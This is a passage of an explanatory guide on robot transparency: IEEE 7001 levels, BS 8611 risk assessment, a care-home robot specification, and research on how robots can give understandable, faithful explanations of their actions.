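Some people think proven reliability matters more than any explanation. Winfield, who chaired the group that wrote IEEE 7001, argued for the new standard in a blog post, and a reader makes this point in a comment under it. The reader writes that people want to know their food won't make them sick, but they don't go to see how a cow becomes a burger; they assume the right people are checking.

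This is largely true of residents, who gain little from hearing how obstacle detection works. A care home should choose a robot that never hits anyone and explains nothing over one that explains itself but sometimes hits people. But the people who check the robot need to see how the system works, so the objection is itself a reason for transparency towards them. A nurse also can't tell from a good delivery record whether the next dose will be late, and a reliable robot may still serve the same wing last every day. In its description of the standard, IEEE adds that people who find a care robot puzzling may have less confidence in it and use it less, however well it works.

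Another objection is that critics hold machines to a stricter standard than people. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that much human decision-making is opaque too, and that people may demand too much of machines because they overestimate how transparent humans are. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues offer a psychological explanation: people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide (summarised by Emma Young, 2022, for the British Psychological Society).

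Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reduces the double standard argument to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. Hill rejects the argument. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* defends a double standard and describes two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard than humans. Yeung and Weller point out that lawyers have long expected transparency from human decision-makers too, above all from public authorities.

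Most requests for robot transparency do not hold robots to a higher standard than people. A porter who brought medicine late would have to say why, but nobody would expect him to describe how his brain works. A time-stamped log of every decision is more than any employer asks of a porter. But an investigator can question a porter, who would reasonably resent such a log, whereas the log does a robot no harm, though it may harm the people the robot records. The objection that robots are held to a higher standard is stronger against demanding a complete causal account of every movement a neural network produces. The useful question is therefore how much transparency each person needs, which a buyer can specify using IEEE 7001.

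### The groups and levels in IEEE 7001

IEEE approved the standard in December 2021, published it in March 2022 and offers the text for free (IEEE, 2022). It covers both robots and pure software, and serves as an "umbrella" standard from which others can derive standards for particular fields.

In the draft that Winfield and colleagues describe, information from a system or its designers counts towards transparency only if it is honest, meaningful to the recipient and "relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behavior". Honest information is neither false nor deceptive. If the robot turned back because of a faulty scanner, answering "why?" with "The dining room was clear" would be deceptive even if it were true. Because the definition includes information from designers, a misleading brochure would not count either.

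The standard distinguishes five groups of stakeholders: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5, and a system's level for one group does not indicate its level for another. Each level from 1 up is a testable, pass-or-fail requirement on the system, its documents or its maker's procedures. The drafters set level 1 at what a well-designed robot of the time would already offer. The higher levels are harder to meet, and some were beyond what anyone could then build.

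*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) summarises the user levels of the published standard, which differ slightly from those in the draft.

| Level for users | 2021 draft, for robots | Published standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual describing how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Information on how the system works in general, including any relevant data |
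| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | The same information in interactive form |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | Answers to "why?" about specific cases |
| 4 | A "what would you do if ...?" function | Answers to hypothetical questions |
| 5 | Not defined | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation |

In the draft, these levels are not cumulative, so a maker can provide a "why?" function without a simulation. Level 4 is meant to help users predict the robot's behavior. Winfield and colleagues give the examples of a user asking what the robot would do if the user fell down or forgot their medicine.

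In 2021 they regarded levels 3 and 4 as beyond the state of the art in robotics. A robot can now carry a language model that answers "why?" and "what if?" questions fluently, so the presence of such a function proves much less than it did. Winikoff and colleagues find a gap in the standard's own example of a medical diagnosis system, where the assessment covers these questions but not how the system derives its answers or whether they match the actual reasons. The definition of transparency includes honesty, but an assessor who only confirms that the function exists will not have tested for it.

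The draft's levels for accident investigators are cumulative, so each includes those below it.

| Level for investigators | What the 2021 draft requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | The same log in an existing open or industry format, with high-level decisions added |
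| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools from the designers that help investigators visualise the log |

At level 3, the log of the late delivery would record that the robot chose the dining room, and at level 4 it would also record that the robot did so because it had registered an obstacle in the corridor. Winikoff and colleagues confirm that the published standard still requires an event data recorder for investigators, but a contract should take its exact wording from the published text, not the draft.

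In the draft, level 1 for the public requires a system to be recognisable as a machine and to identify itself at the start of an interaction. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data the system collects. Certifiers get documents showing how the maker tested the system, then a simulation, and at higher levels possibly the source code and everything they need to repeat the tests. The levels for lawyers concern the company more than the robot. They require certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance, and audit trails for all of these.

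### Assessing a toy and specifying a vacuum cleaner

A System Transparency Assessment uses the standard to determine which levels an existing system meets. A maker or buyer can also use it to write a System Transparency Specification, which sets the levels a future system should meet. Winfield and colleagues illustrate these uses with two fictional products: RoboTED, a talking teddy bear with cameras for eyes, and nextVac's robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes.

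| Group | RoboTED, assessed | nextVac's cleaner, specified |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2: a manual for parents and an online visual guide | 1 and 2: a manual and a visual guide for operators and managers |
| Public | 1: it announces itself as a robot when it wakes | 1 and 2: lights and sounds show what it is doing, and physical cues show where its sensors are |
| Certifiers | 2: a toy safety certificate and a description of how the maker validated it | 3: a simulation as well |
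| Investigators | 2: a data log | 3: a log that includes high-level decisions |
| Lawyers | 2: an ethical risk assessment | 4: complete audit trails |

The assessment of the toy bear records its level of transparency but does not show whether that level is sufficient. For example, a child cannot ask the bear why it did something, and the assessment does not show whether that is acceptable.

The specification is more informative, because nextVac has to justify what it leaves out. It omits the "why?" and "what if?" functions because the cleaner has few behaviours, which lights and sounds can indicate. It omits logged reasons on similar grounds, adding that the robot does not learn. The argument is convincing for users but weaker for investigators. A robot with few behaviours also has few reasons to record, so logging them would be easy. Investigators may need to know whether the robot stopped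 for a person or for a reflection on the floor, and a log entry that says only "stopped" would not help them much.

### Using a risk assessment to choose the level

Winfield and colleagues recommend an ethical risk assessment under BS 8611 to guide the choice of transparency levels. The current edition, *BS 8611:2023*, published by the British national standards body, BSI, revises the 2016 original mainly to help users identify ethical risks. It is written for managers, operators and system integrators as well as designers, so a care home can use it too.

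Winfield and Winkle (2020) explain the method in *RoboTed*, using the 2016 edition. An ethical harm is anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm, and the risk depends on how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. The 2016 edition lists 20 hazards, including deception, loss of trust and loss of privacy. The team identifies the hazards that apply, judges each risk and decides how to reduce it.

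For the teddy bear, they rated it a high risk that nobody could investigate an accident because there was no log. They therefore added a secure data logger, which is why the later assessment could give the toy level 2 for investigators. They also found a high risk that a child would not know when her parents were listening through the bear, so they had it announce when this mode is on and transmit the parents' own voices. They considered it so risky for parents to rely on the bear as a child minder that they suggested removing the function altogether rather than explaining it better.

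No formula converts a risk into a level, but a workable procedure is to take each serious hazard, ask who could prevent or investigate the harm and what that person would need to know, and choose the lowest level that provides that information. Sometimes no level does; for example, the signal that parents are listening is not on the draft's scale for users. A level 3 function also responds only when someone asks, so it would not have warned the nurse as the robot turned back from the trolley.

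People seem to want more transparency when more is at stake. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), a small panel rated the minimum transparency medical software should have, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rose from 6.5 for informing a patient to 7.7 for choosing a treatment. Individual ratings typically varied by two to four points, more than the 1.2-point rise, so this is only weak evidence, and it concerns software rather than robots.

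BS 8611 has also been useful in a real case. McGinn, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, studied a robot that a European hospital was introducing in its radiology department. They first used an ethics canvas, a worksheet for considering who is affected and how. They found 49 likely effects on people and 11 ways in which failure or misuse could disrupt the service, and proposed eight countermeasures. They then applied BS 8611, identified nine risks with a high likelihood and added eight more countermeasures. The second method evidently revealed things that the first had missed, but Winfield was one of the researchers, so this was not an independent trial of the guide.

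The result depends heavily on who takes part in the assessment. Winfield and Winkle call the process subjective and note that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as overtrust. The missing log was not on the 2016 list. Winfield and Winkle advise teams to involve users of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds and to repeat the assessment as the product develops. *X-HAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2025), which proposes techniques for finding ethical hazards in assistive robots, gives a further reason to involve a range of users: these hazards affect groups differently, and users of such robots may already be at a disadvantage with technology.

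### Limits of the standard and its use since 2022

Makers can easily misuse IEEE 7001 by advertising a robot as "compliant". Under the draft, a robot complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a user manual could be enough. Winfield and colleagues call the claim misleading on its own and want makers to report the level for every group.

The drafters also admit that the standard does not specify how to achieve any level, and that some levels require techniques that were not ready when they wrote it. They disagreed about whether a robot should interpret its own records for people, since interpretation can introduce errors that a plain log would not contain. More transparency can also conflict with privacy and security. A robot that tells a visitor why it is waiting outside room 12 may disclose a resident's illness, and a detailed public description of the medicine drawer could help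 a thief.

There is little evidence that manufacturers use the standard. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes its groups and procedures, and *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a survey, cites it, but citations don't show that products have been assessed against it. *Towards Transparent Ethical AI* (2025) still finds that many robots fall short on transparency. Winfield and colleagues had hoped for offshoot standards in fields such as health care, but IEEE lists no active projects for the working group. IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* mentions a certification programme, CertifAIEd, that includes transparency. A buyer who is shown the CertifAIEd mark should still ask for the 7001 level for each group.

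Winikoff and colleagues have developed the most useful supplement, a form that records how reliable a system's explanations are and why. They applied it to six systems, including a service robot that brings coffee and logs its actions and the reasons for them. The robot's explanations are reliable because they come straight from the planner, but its developers have to put them together by hand. So far only Winikoff and colleagues have used the form.

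The newer technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), which covers explainability for AI in general, sets out aims for a longer list of stakeholders, including the "subjects" of AI systems. That category suits a resident who depends on the robot but never operates it, whereas IEEE 7001 leaves the buyer to decide whether the resident is a user or a bystander. TS 6254 does not address the particular problems of machines that move among people.

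### A specification for the care-home robot

The home identifies four serious hazards in its risk assessment: a nurse may not learn of a delay soon enough, a resident may believe the robot would notice if she fell, the robot may record people in their bedrooms, and an accident may leave no usable trace. The home treats residents as users. Its specification follows the draft's levels, except for level 5 for users, which comes from the published standard.

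| Group | Required, and why | Declined, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Users (nurses and residents) | 1: a manual for staff and a single page for residents, which states that the robot does not notice falls. 3: a "why?" button, because nurses have to decide who carries the next dose | 2: staff learn as much by following the robot on one round. 4: a resident who is sure that it would notice a fall will not ask. 5: it would have to track what each resident knows |
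| Visitors | 1 and 2: they have had no training, and the robot's cameras pass open bedroom doors | Above 2: the assessment found no hazard to visitors that calls for more |
| Certifiers | 3: a simulation lets them try encounters with frail people that would be too dangerous to stage | Above 3: the route planner is conventional. The home asks only for details of the data used to train the person detector |
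| Investigators | 4: they need the reason for a detour as well as the sensor data to tell a trolley from a faulty scanner | 5: the robot has few behaviours, so a technician can read the log as plain text |
| Lawyers | 2: a court may ask whether the maker foresaw that a resident would get up to look for a late robot | 3 and 4: governance records and audit trails would add cost and seldom bear on a late dose |

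Three clauses cover what the levels leave out. The robot must alert the nurse, without being asked, as soon as it expects to be more than two minutes late. Its answers must agree with its log. The log must store distances and outlines instead of video, which departs from level 1 for investigators if that level is read strictly as requiring full playback of the scene. The maker must also name the open format it uses for the log. When Winfield and colleagues wrote, no such format existed for robots in general, so a robot that logged every reason could still have missed level 3, and therefore level 4.

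The home can test all this in a morning before paying. Staff push a trolley across the east corridor, send the robot off and check that the alert arrives. When the robot reaches the room, they press the button, and the answer has to mention the obstruction. Then they clear the corridor, fill the dining room with people and send the robot again, and it fails if it still gives a trolley as the reason. Someone playing a visitor also asks the robot why it is waiting outside room 12, and it must answer without revealing who lives there or what is in the drawer.

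## Choosing what to explain and putting it in terms people understand

The care home's contract requires a "why?" button and a warning when the robot will be late, but someone still has to decide what the robot tells people. To decide well, the robot's maker needs to know what those people ask and what they already believe.

### What people ask, and when they want reasons

Wachowiak and colleagues used 15 videos and seven written scenarios to collect questions about household robots. The videos showed robots tidying bedrooms, folding clothes or cooking, and the texts listed what a robot had done while its owner was out. Each participant saw six or seven scenarios, wrote questions the robot should be able to answer, and rated the importance of each answer from 1 to 5. One researcher sorted the questions into 12 categories. A second sorted a sample of 96 and agreed with the first on 79% of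 them.

People rated some of the less common questions as the most important. They asked most often about details of what the robot had done (21.4% of questions), such as the temperature it had cooked something at, followed by its abilities (12.6%) and how well the task had gone (10.7%). Questions about possible problems, such as what happens if the robot drops something, made up only 6.1% but had the highest average importance, 4.01. Questions about how the robot knew something, for example that food was ready to serve, came just behind. "Why" questions, the focus of most research, made up 9.8% and had an average importance of 3.58, ahead only of questions about the robot's beliefs, feelings and opinions.

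A robot can answer most of the common questions from a good log. For the important ones, someone has to work out beforehand what the robot does if, say, the resident is asleep or the drawer jams. People's questions also depend on what they have seen. Questions about details of the task made up 36% of those asked after a written report, but 16% after a video. A nurse who reads about a delivery on her phone will probably want more of these details than one who watches it.

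The low rating for "why" questions doesn't show that people can do without reasons, because most of the robots they saw were working properly and participants had to come up with questions whether or not anything puzzled them. *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024) included more situations in which something went wrong. In that study, 186 people watched 16 videos of seven types of situation, ranging from successful interactions to errors and tasks the robot could not do, and indicated how the robot should communicate afterwards. Explaining why was one of the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except when the robot acted normally and succeeded. Other responses, such as apologising or asking for help, suited far fewer situations.

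Surprise probably accounts for much of the difference. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, give the example of a robot asked to load used cups into the dishwasher. It is standing near the table with the cups, but it goes to open the dishwasher first because it can't open the door with its gripper full. They showed 33 students and academics a picture of a kitchen robot and written scenarios like this one. Each additional point of surprise on a five-point scale more than tripled the odds that someone wanted an explanation (odds ratio 3.30). By their figures, roughly four in ten people want one when they are not surprised at all, and about nine in ten when their surprise is at the middle of the scale.

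Participants also rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness. The examples in this table apply them to the care-home detour.

| Content | For the detour, this might be | Average usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The key circumstances | "A trolley is blocking the east corridor, so I am going through the dining room." | 4.38 |
| The same, plus a redundant action | "... and then I will drive to room 12." | 4.06 |
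| Many current beliefs | "The corridor is blocked, the dining room is open, the drawer is locked and my battery is at 80%." | 3.88 |
| Many current intentions | "I intend to cross the dining room, turn left, stop at room 12 and unlock the drawer." | 3.34 |
| The overall goal | "I am delivering medicine." | 1.59 |
| The action alone | "I am turning round." | 1.53 |

The two explanations at the bottom of the table tell the nurse only what she can see or already knows. The survey was small, and its participants were people at a university who read about a robot but never interacted with one. Each person gave several of the 120 answers on surprise. The exact odds ratio may not hold elsewhere, but the gap between 1.5 and 4.4 is too large to dismiss.

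### Why this and not that

Someone who finds a robot's action surprising usually expected a different one. A contrastive explanation says why the robot chose its action over that alternative. Wachowiak and colleagues found that only 28% of "why" questions stated the alternative, so the robot usually has to infer it. When someone asks "Why did you choose the orange?", a reasonable guess is that they expected the robot to choose another fruit on the table.

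The robot also needs to identify what was wrong with the alternative. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats the person's question as a temporary constraint on the planner. If the person asks "Why not the east corridor?", the planner looks for a route that uses it. With the trolley in the way, the planner finds no such route, and the robot can give that as the reason. If the corridor were only crowded, the planner might find a route that takes nine minutes, and the robot could reply that going through the dining room was quicker.

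This works only if the robot correctly identifies the alternative the person is asking about. A nurse who already knows about the trolley may be asking why the robot didn't wait for the porter or call her to move it. Telling her that the corridor is blocked wouldn't answer that question. The robot could answer both possible questions or ask which one she means, though a nurse carrying a tray may not want to stop and talk.

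Experiments give contrastive explanations less support than the theory suggests. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) showed 100 people online three maps, each with a robot's route, and seven levels of explanation, including none. The simplest explanation was "We move east at grid 10." Others added that this led to the shortest route, or to the one that left the most choices open later. Longer versions described either every step or only the critical ones, where a different choice would have changed the outcome.

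Adding a reason raised people's ratings of how well they understood. Describing only the critical steps lowered those ratings, although people read the text faster. More people preferred the version with every step (57.7%) than the shorter one (26.3%). The full contrastive version, which combined critical steps with reasons, also saved time but did not improve understanding, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Their overall conclusion that contrastive explanations increase understanding is more favourable than these results. But the task was a poor test of contrastive explanations, because nothing in it led participants to expect a different route. Participants also rated their own understanding, and the researchers did not check whether those ratings were accurate.

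### Finding the smallest difference that matters

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) formalized the idea of correcting a listener's mental model just enough, and called the method model reconciliation. A model here is a list of facts about the task: the current situation, the goal, and each action's requirements, effects and cost.

One example is a robot called Fetch, which must tuck in its arm and lower its body before it drives, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this will think that tucking in the arm is a waste of time. That person's model differs from the robot's in several ways, but to justify its plan, the robot needs to explain only that it can't drive unless its arm is tucked in.

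To apply the method to the detour, suppose the nurse's model differs from the robot's in four ways. The robot's usual route takes three minutes.

| Fact | The nurse believes | The robot's model | Does correcting this alone justify the detour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| East corridor | Open | Blocked | Yes |
| Time through the dining room | 6 minutes | 7 minutes, because the robot slows down near people | No |
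| Garden door | Locked | Open | No |
| Garden ramp | The robot can climb it | Too steep for the robot | No |

The software first checks whether the plan needs explaining, which it does if the nurse believes another plan would be faster. She thinks the detour takes six minutes and the corridor three, so the detour needs explaining.

The software then changes one fact in H at a time to match the robot's model, and checks again after each change. If no single change is enough, it tries combinations. Correcting the time through the dining room makes the detour look even worse. Marking the corridor as blocked removes the three-minute route, which makes the detour the best plan she knows of, so cost(detour, H) now equals best(H). The search stops, and the robot tells her only that the corridor is blocked. She still believes the detour takes six minutes. That doesn't affect the explanation, but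 a message about the delay should give the right time.

Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation complete if it makes the robot's plan the best one in the corrected model. They compare this one, the shortest complete explanation, with simpler methods. Listing every difference would also be complete, but it would burden the nurse with the garden door and the ramp. Listing only the differences that concern the plan's actions would be worse here. It would tell her that the robot drives slowly in the dining room but leave out the corridor, because the robot didn't take it.

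The shortest explanation can stop being convincing once the person learns more. Suppose the nurse finds out the next day that the garden door was open, and reckons that the garden route takes five minutes. The detour looks foolish again until she learns about the steep ramp. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a stricter kind of explanation, which stays valid whatever other differences come to light. Here it would include both the blocked corridor and the ramp. That is too much for a phone message, but staff who work with the robot every day could learn about the ramp once, in training.

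In a later paper, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these ideas with maps of a disaster site where rubble blocked some paths. Twenty-two people played the robot and explained its route by marking changes on a teammate's outdated map. Those free to choose what to mark mostly marked every difference, while those asked to use as little information as possible mostly produced the shortest complete explanation. Another 27 people played the teammate and judged whether the robot's routes were the best available. They were mostly right after an explanation, but every group could ask for one, so it is hard to tell how much the explanations helped.

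The same experiment measured how much less efficient the robot becomes when it avoids explanations by doing what people expect. The expected plans had an average cost of 16 units, compared with 5.5 for the robot's best plans, which took an average of 2.5 facts to explain. A compromise came to 8.5 units and took one fact. In the care home, the expected plan might be to wait behind the trolley until someone moved it, and it would be much better to explain the corridor in one sentence than to wait.

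About a third of the time, participants asked for an explanation even though the robot's route was the best on their own map. The method assumes people can work out the best plan from the facts they have, but they often can't, or don't want to risk being wrong. A nurse who knows about the trolley may still need to hear that the dining room is the quickest way round.

A bigger difficulty is that the method requires the person's model, which nobody has. For the nurse, the maker could start from the robot's map from before the round and assume she knows nothing newer. This assumption is crude but often right. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) instead infers what the person believes from her question. If the user of a wheelchair-mounted robot arm asks why it can't grasp the "greenish cup", she evidently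 believes that the cup exists and that the robot has detected it. A language model checks whether the robot knows this type of object, could do the action after all, currently detects the object, and is blocked by an unmet condition. The first mismatch becomes the explanation.

The user can also correct the robot. If it refuses to put something in the microwave because it has recorded the door as closed, she can reply that the door is open, and the software changes its record. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) supports this more generally, arguing that in real settings neither the person nor the robot is likely to start with a complete model. If the nurse has just pushed the trolley away herself, the robot's map needs correcting. It would be sensible to let her reply "the corridor is clear" and have the robot plan through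 the corridor again while its scanner checks whether she is right.

All these methods need a list of facts that software can read and compare, which a conventional planner has but a vision-language-action model may not. These methods also explain the plan using information in the robot's model, so an explanation gives the true reason only if the planner used that information.

### Fitting the answer to the listener

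The nurse, the technician and the resident need different answers partly because they start with different beliefs. The technician may have walked past the trolley and may want to know why the robot didn't detect it until it was two metres away. The resident probably knows nothing about the robot's routes. She expects her medicine at five past eight, and when it doesn't come she may think that someone has forgotten it or changed the prescription. "Your medicine is here" is the part of the answer that would correct that belief.

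If the resident has poor hearing, the robot should also show this sentence in large letters on a screen at her eye level, and leave it there until she has taken the medicine. Making the robot louder would let her neighbours know that she takes medicine, and wouldn't make distorted speech clear. None of the experiments in this section set out to test people with hearing loss, so the home should try the screen with its own residents, including some who also have poor sight.

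Speech, screens, lights and gestures suit different content. People can hear speech while looking elsewhere, but they can't go back to it. They can reread a message on a phone or screen, but they have to look at it. A light visible from the far end of a corridor can show that the robot is waiting or about to turn left, but not that a trolley is in the way. People will understand the light only if its meaning is obvious or they have been taught it.

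Gestures have the same limit. *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020) describes an online experiment in which 372 people watched videos of a robot failing to hand over a cup that was just out of its reach. The robot shook its head in some versions, but people said it should explain itself in all of them. When it shook its head without having moved its arm, people also wanted to know why it had disobeyed, so gestures that look like refusal are a bad way to show that a robot is unable to do something.

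In *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025) used a language model to adapt explanations to individual users of a kitchen robot and a robot that patrols a rehabilitation unit and sends alerts to nurses' phones. After each explanation, the model extracts what the user has presumably learned, for example that obstacles can stop the robot, and the system stores it with the date. When the same person asks a related question later, the system estimates the probability that she still remembers it as e^(−λt), where t is the time since she heard it and λ is the rate of forgetting, which can be set differently for each user. It then chooses one of four levels of detail, from a complete explanation to a single short sentence.

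The best of the three designs had the language model write a full explanation first and then shorten it if the user already knew something relevant. This design shortened explanations only when it should. But the users were simulated, so the result shows that the software adjusts the length as intended, not that anyone understands the robot better. The system also relies on people learning what they hear. A nurse who was on the telephone during the first explanation would get a one-sentence reminder of something she never took in. The system also has to track what residents know, which the home declined in its specification. A short standard answer with a button for more detail achieves much of the same effect without any memory.

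### Too much detail, jargon and answers nobody asked for

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* accepts length as a first approximation of how hard an explanation is to understand, but it is only a rough measure. Studies disagree about how much explanation people want. Wang and colleagues' participants rated an explanation lower if it included a single redundant action, and *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction* cites an earlier study in which people liked concise summaries and wanted the robot to answer only a few follow-up questions. Chen and colleagues' participants preferred to have every step, but they were sitting at a computer evaluating a whole route, which is closer to the technician's position than the nurse's. Someone in the middle of other work normally needs to know only the circumstance that mattered and its consequence for her.

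Jargon harms an explanation far more than an extra clause does. In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) compared two ways for a robot to justify its actions after learning by trial and reward. One used Q-values, the robot's estimates of the total reward an action will eventually bring, as in "I moved to the right because it has a Q-value of 0.621". The other gave the action's chance of success, such as an 89.7% probability of reaching the table. The researchers analysed ratings from 183 people on a scale from 0 to 10.

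| Raters | Q-value | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 84 people with little or no knowledge of machine learning | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| 22 people who considered themselves experts | 7.33 | 8.36 |

The experts found both versions useful, so engineers who test explanations on each other will not notice the problem. Even room names can be jargon to a resident who thinks of the dining room as "where we have breakfast".

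An explanation can be short and plain but still not answer the person's question. In the handover experiment, people's questions depended on what they had just watched. If the arm kept moving, they asked what the robot was trying to do, and if it did nothing, they asked about its earlier behaviour. A standard message that the cup was out of reach would have left some of these questions unanswered. Makers can find such gaps by recording what staff and residents ask during the first weeks, along with what the robot had just done, and comparing that list with the answers the robot can give.

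### Testing whether people have understood

Most results so far are ratings, and people can like an explanation without learning anything from it. A better test is to ask them what the robot will do next. *A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) used both ratings and predictions with a robot that had learned to open medicine bottles with safety caps. The robot chose its actions by combining a planner, which tracked the sequence of pushes, twists and pulls, with a model of the forces on its gripper.

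Edmonds and colleagues divided 150 people into five groups. Everyone watched videos of a robot succeeding once and failing once at opening a bottle. One group saw only the videos. Three groups also saw a live display of the robot's planned steps, the forces, or both, and the last group read a short summary afterwards of why the robot had succeeded or failed. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot to open a bottle. Finally, they watched a new attempt without explanations and predicted each next action from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

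| Explanation | Trust | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Written summary afterwards | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| Live display of forces | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Live display of planned steps | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Live display of both | 82.6 | 64.4% |

The planned steps helped people most, and adding the forces made almost no difference. But the robot needed the forces, especially for the most complicated cap. The information that contributes most to a robot's performance may therefore be a poor choice for explaining it to people. The group with the written summary had the lowest trust but predicted significantly better than the group with no explanation. A maker who measured only trust would have discarded a summary that improved people's predictions.

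The summary used words, came after the event and was much less detailed than the display of steps, so the results don't show that displays are better than words. Edmonds and colleagues also count correct predictions as a measure of trust, but such predictions are more naturally a measure of understanding, since someone who doesn't trust a robot can still correctly predict that it is about to fail.

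Love, Andriella and Alenyà, in *What Would I Do If...?*, ran this kind of test outside the laboratory. For four days, a robot in the entrance hall of a university building tried to get passers-by to talk to it. Those who came over saw a picture of the moment when the robot had chosen whom to address. A third of the 92 participants got only a description of the decision. Another third also got a reason, such as that the person was looking at the robot. The rest got the reason and a counterfactual sentence about what the robot would have done otherwise. Everyone then predicted the robot's choice in a similar imaginary scene, scoring 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong one.

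The average was 0.06 with no reason, 0.23 with a reason, and 0.03 with the reason and the counterfactual sentence. The extra sentence apparently cancelled the benefit. Love and colleagues suggest that it overloaded people or gave them a false idea of the robot's intentions. Individual scores varied by about 0.9 around these averages, so the differences are small and the experiment needs repeating. The result is still a reason to avoid adding "otherwise I would have ..." to every message. In Cruz and colleagues' study, non-experts gave slightly higher ratings to explanations that compared two actions, but the robot was replying to someone who had asked why it hadn't done the other thing, and nobody tested whether the raters had understood.

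A care home can run a similar test with a few cards. Half the nurses read the robot's message about the trolley and half don't, to show how many guess correctly without it. Each card describes a new situation: the trolley is still there at the next round, someone has moved it, or a second trolley is blocking the dining room as well. The nurses write down which way the robot will go and whether it will be on time, or "I don't know". The technician then stages the same situations with the robot to check their answers. With ten or twenty nurses, the test won't detect a small improvement, but it will expose a message that most of them misread.

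When a robot brings a resident's medicine late, it should tell her whether the medicine is affected and what she should do, rather than describe its route. A carer can check the explanation afterwards by asking her whether anything is wrong with her medicine and what she would do if the robot were late again tomorrow. If she would get up and look for it, the explanation needs rewriting, even if she found it clear.

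## Making sure the explanation gives the real cause

A nurse can understand a robot's message, act on it and predict the robot's next move from it even if the message gives the wrong reason. Makers can find out whether an explanation is plausible by asking the people who hear it, but they have to examine how the robot decided to know whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it gives the real cause.

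Suppose a robot gives the explanation "A trolley is blocking the east corridor" on three different mornings. Looking down the corridor won't show whether the trolley was the real cause of the robot's decision each time.

| What happened | Is there a trolley? | Is the explanation faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner detected the trolley and the robot changed its route | Yes | Yes |
| The scanner mistook glare on the floor for an obstacle and the robot changed its route | No | Yes, although it is wrong about the corridor |
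| A setting keeps the robot out of the corridor at breakfast, so it never checked for obstacles | Yes | No |

The breakfast setting causes the most trouble, because the nurse finds a trolley, has it moved and expects the next dose on time. When glare is the cause, she finds an empty corridor, and the technician knows to check the scanner. "My scanner registered something in the east corridor" would have been accurate in both cases where the scanner played a part, so it is safer for a robot to report what it registered than what is in the corridor.

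An explanation's faithfulness depends mainly on where its information comes from. Sheh and Monteath call an explanation introspective if its information comes from the process that made the decision. They call the opposite post-hoc rationalisation, with many degrees in between. They also point out that infinitely many explanations fit any finite set of actions, but only one matches the decision process. An explanation that fits everything the robot has done so far may therefore still be wrong, and may fail the first time the robot encounters something new.

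### Reading the reason off a plan or behaviour tree

An explanation is most closely linked to the real cause when it uses the same data that selected the action. If the care-home robot saves the result of each check in its behaviour tree as it happens, it can report a failed check with a fixed sentence, such as "Something is blocking the east corridor", so the explanation cannot contain an invented reason.

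Software can also calculate reasons that no single check contains. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that asks people for help by finding someone, approaching them, asking, and confirming that they have helped. Its explanation software builds a causal model of these steps and searches it for a change that would have led to success. The result has the form "Y occurred because X = x. If X = x*, Y* would have occurred instead." For example, the robot might explain that it asked nobody because the only person it detected was too far away, and that it would have asked her if she had been closer.

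This kind of explanation can still go wrong. The software may look up the present situation instead of the saved one, so a nurse who presses the "why?" button after the porter has moved the trolley gets an answer based on a clear corridor. An engineer may change a condition from "obstacle" to "obstacle or more than three people" and forget to change the sentence that goes with it. Another part of the robot may also override the plan. For example, if a separate safety controller stops the robot, the behaviour tree contains the reason for a movement that the robot never made.

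The saved check also doesn't show where the robot's information came from. Sheh and Monteath imagine a service robot that explains a detour by saying, "Because Fred told me to go that way last week." A robot that has learned to avoid a busy corridor could accurately report that its planner gave the corridor a higher penalty, but a technician would also need to know which mornings it learned this from, and few systems keep that information.

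### Letting a language model reword the records

Fixed sentences can't answer every question a nurse might ask, so some makers have a language model answer from the robot's records. The records still come from the decision, but the model's answer can leave out the relevant line, misstate it, or add a cause that isn't in the records.

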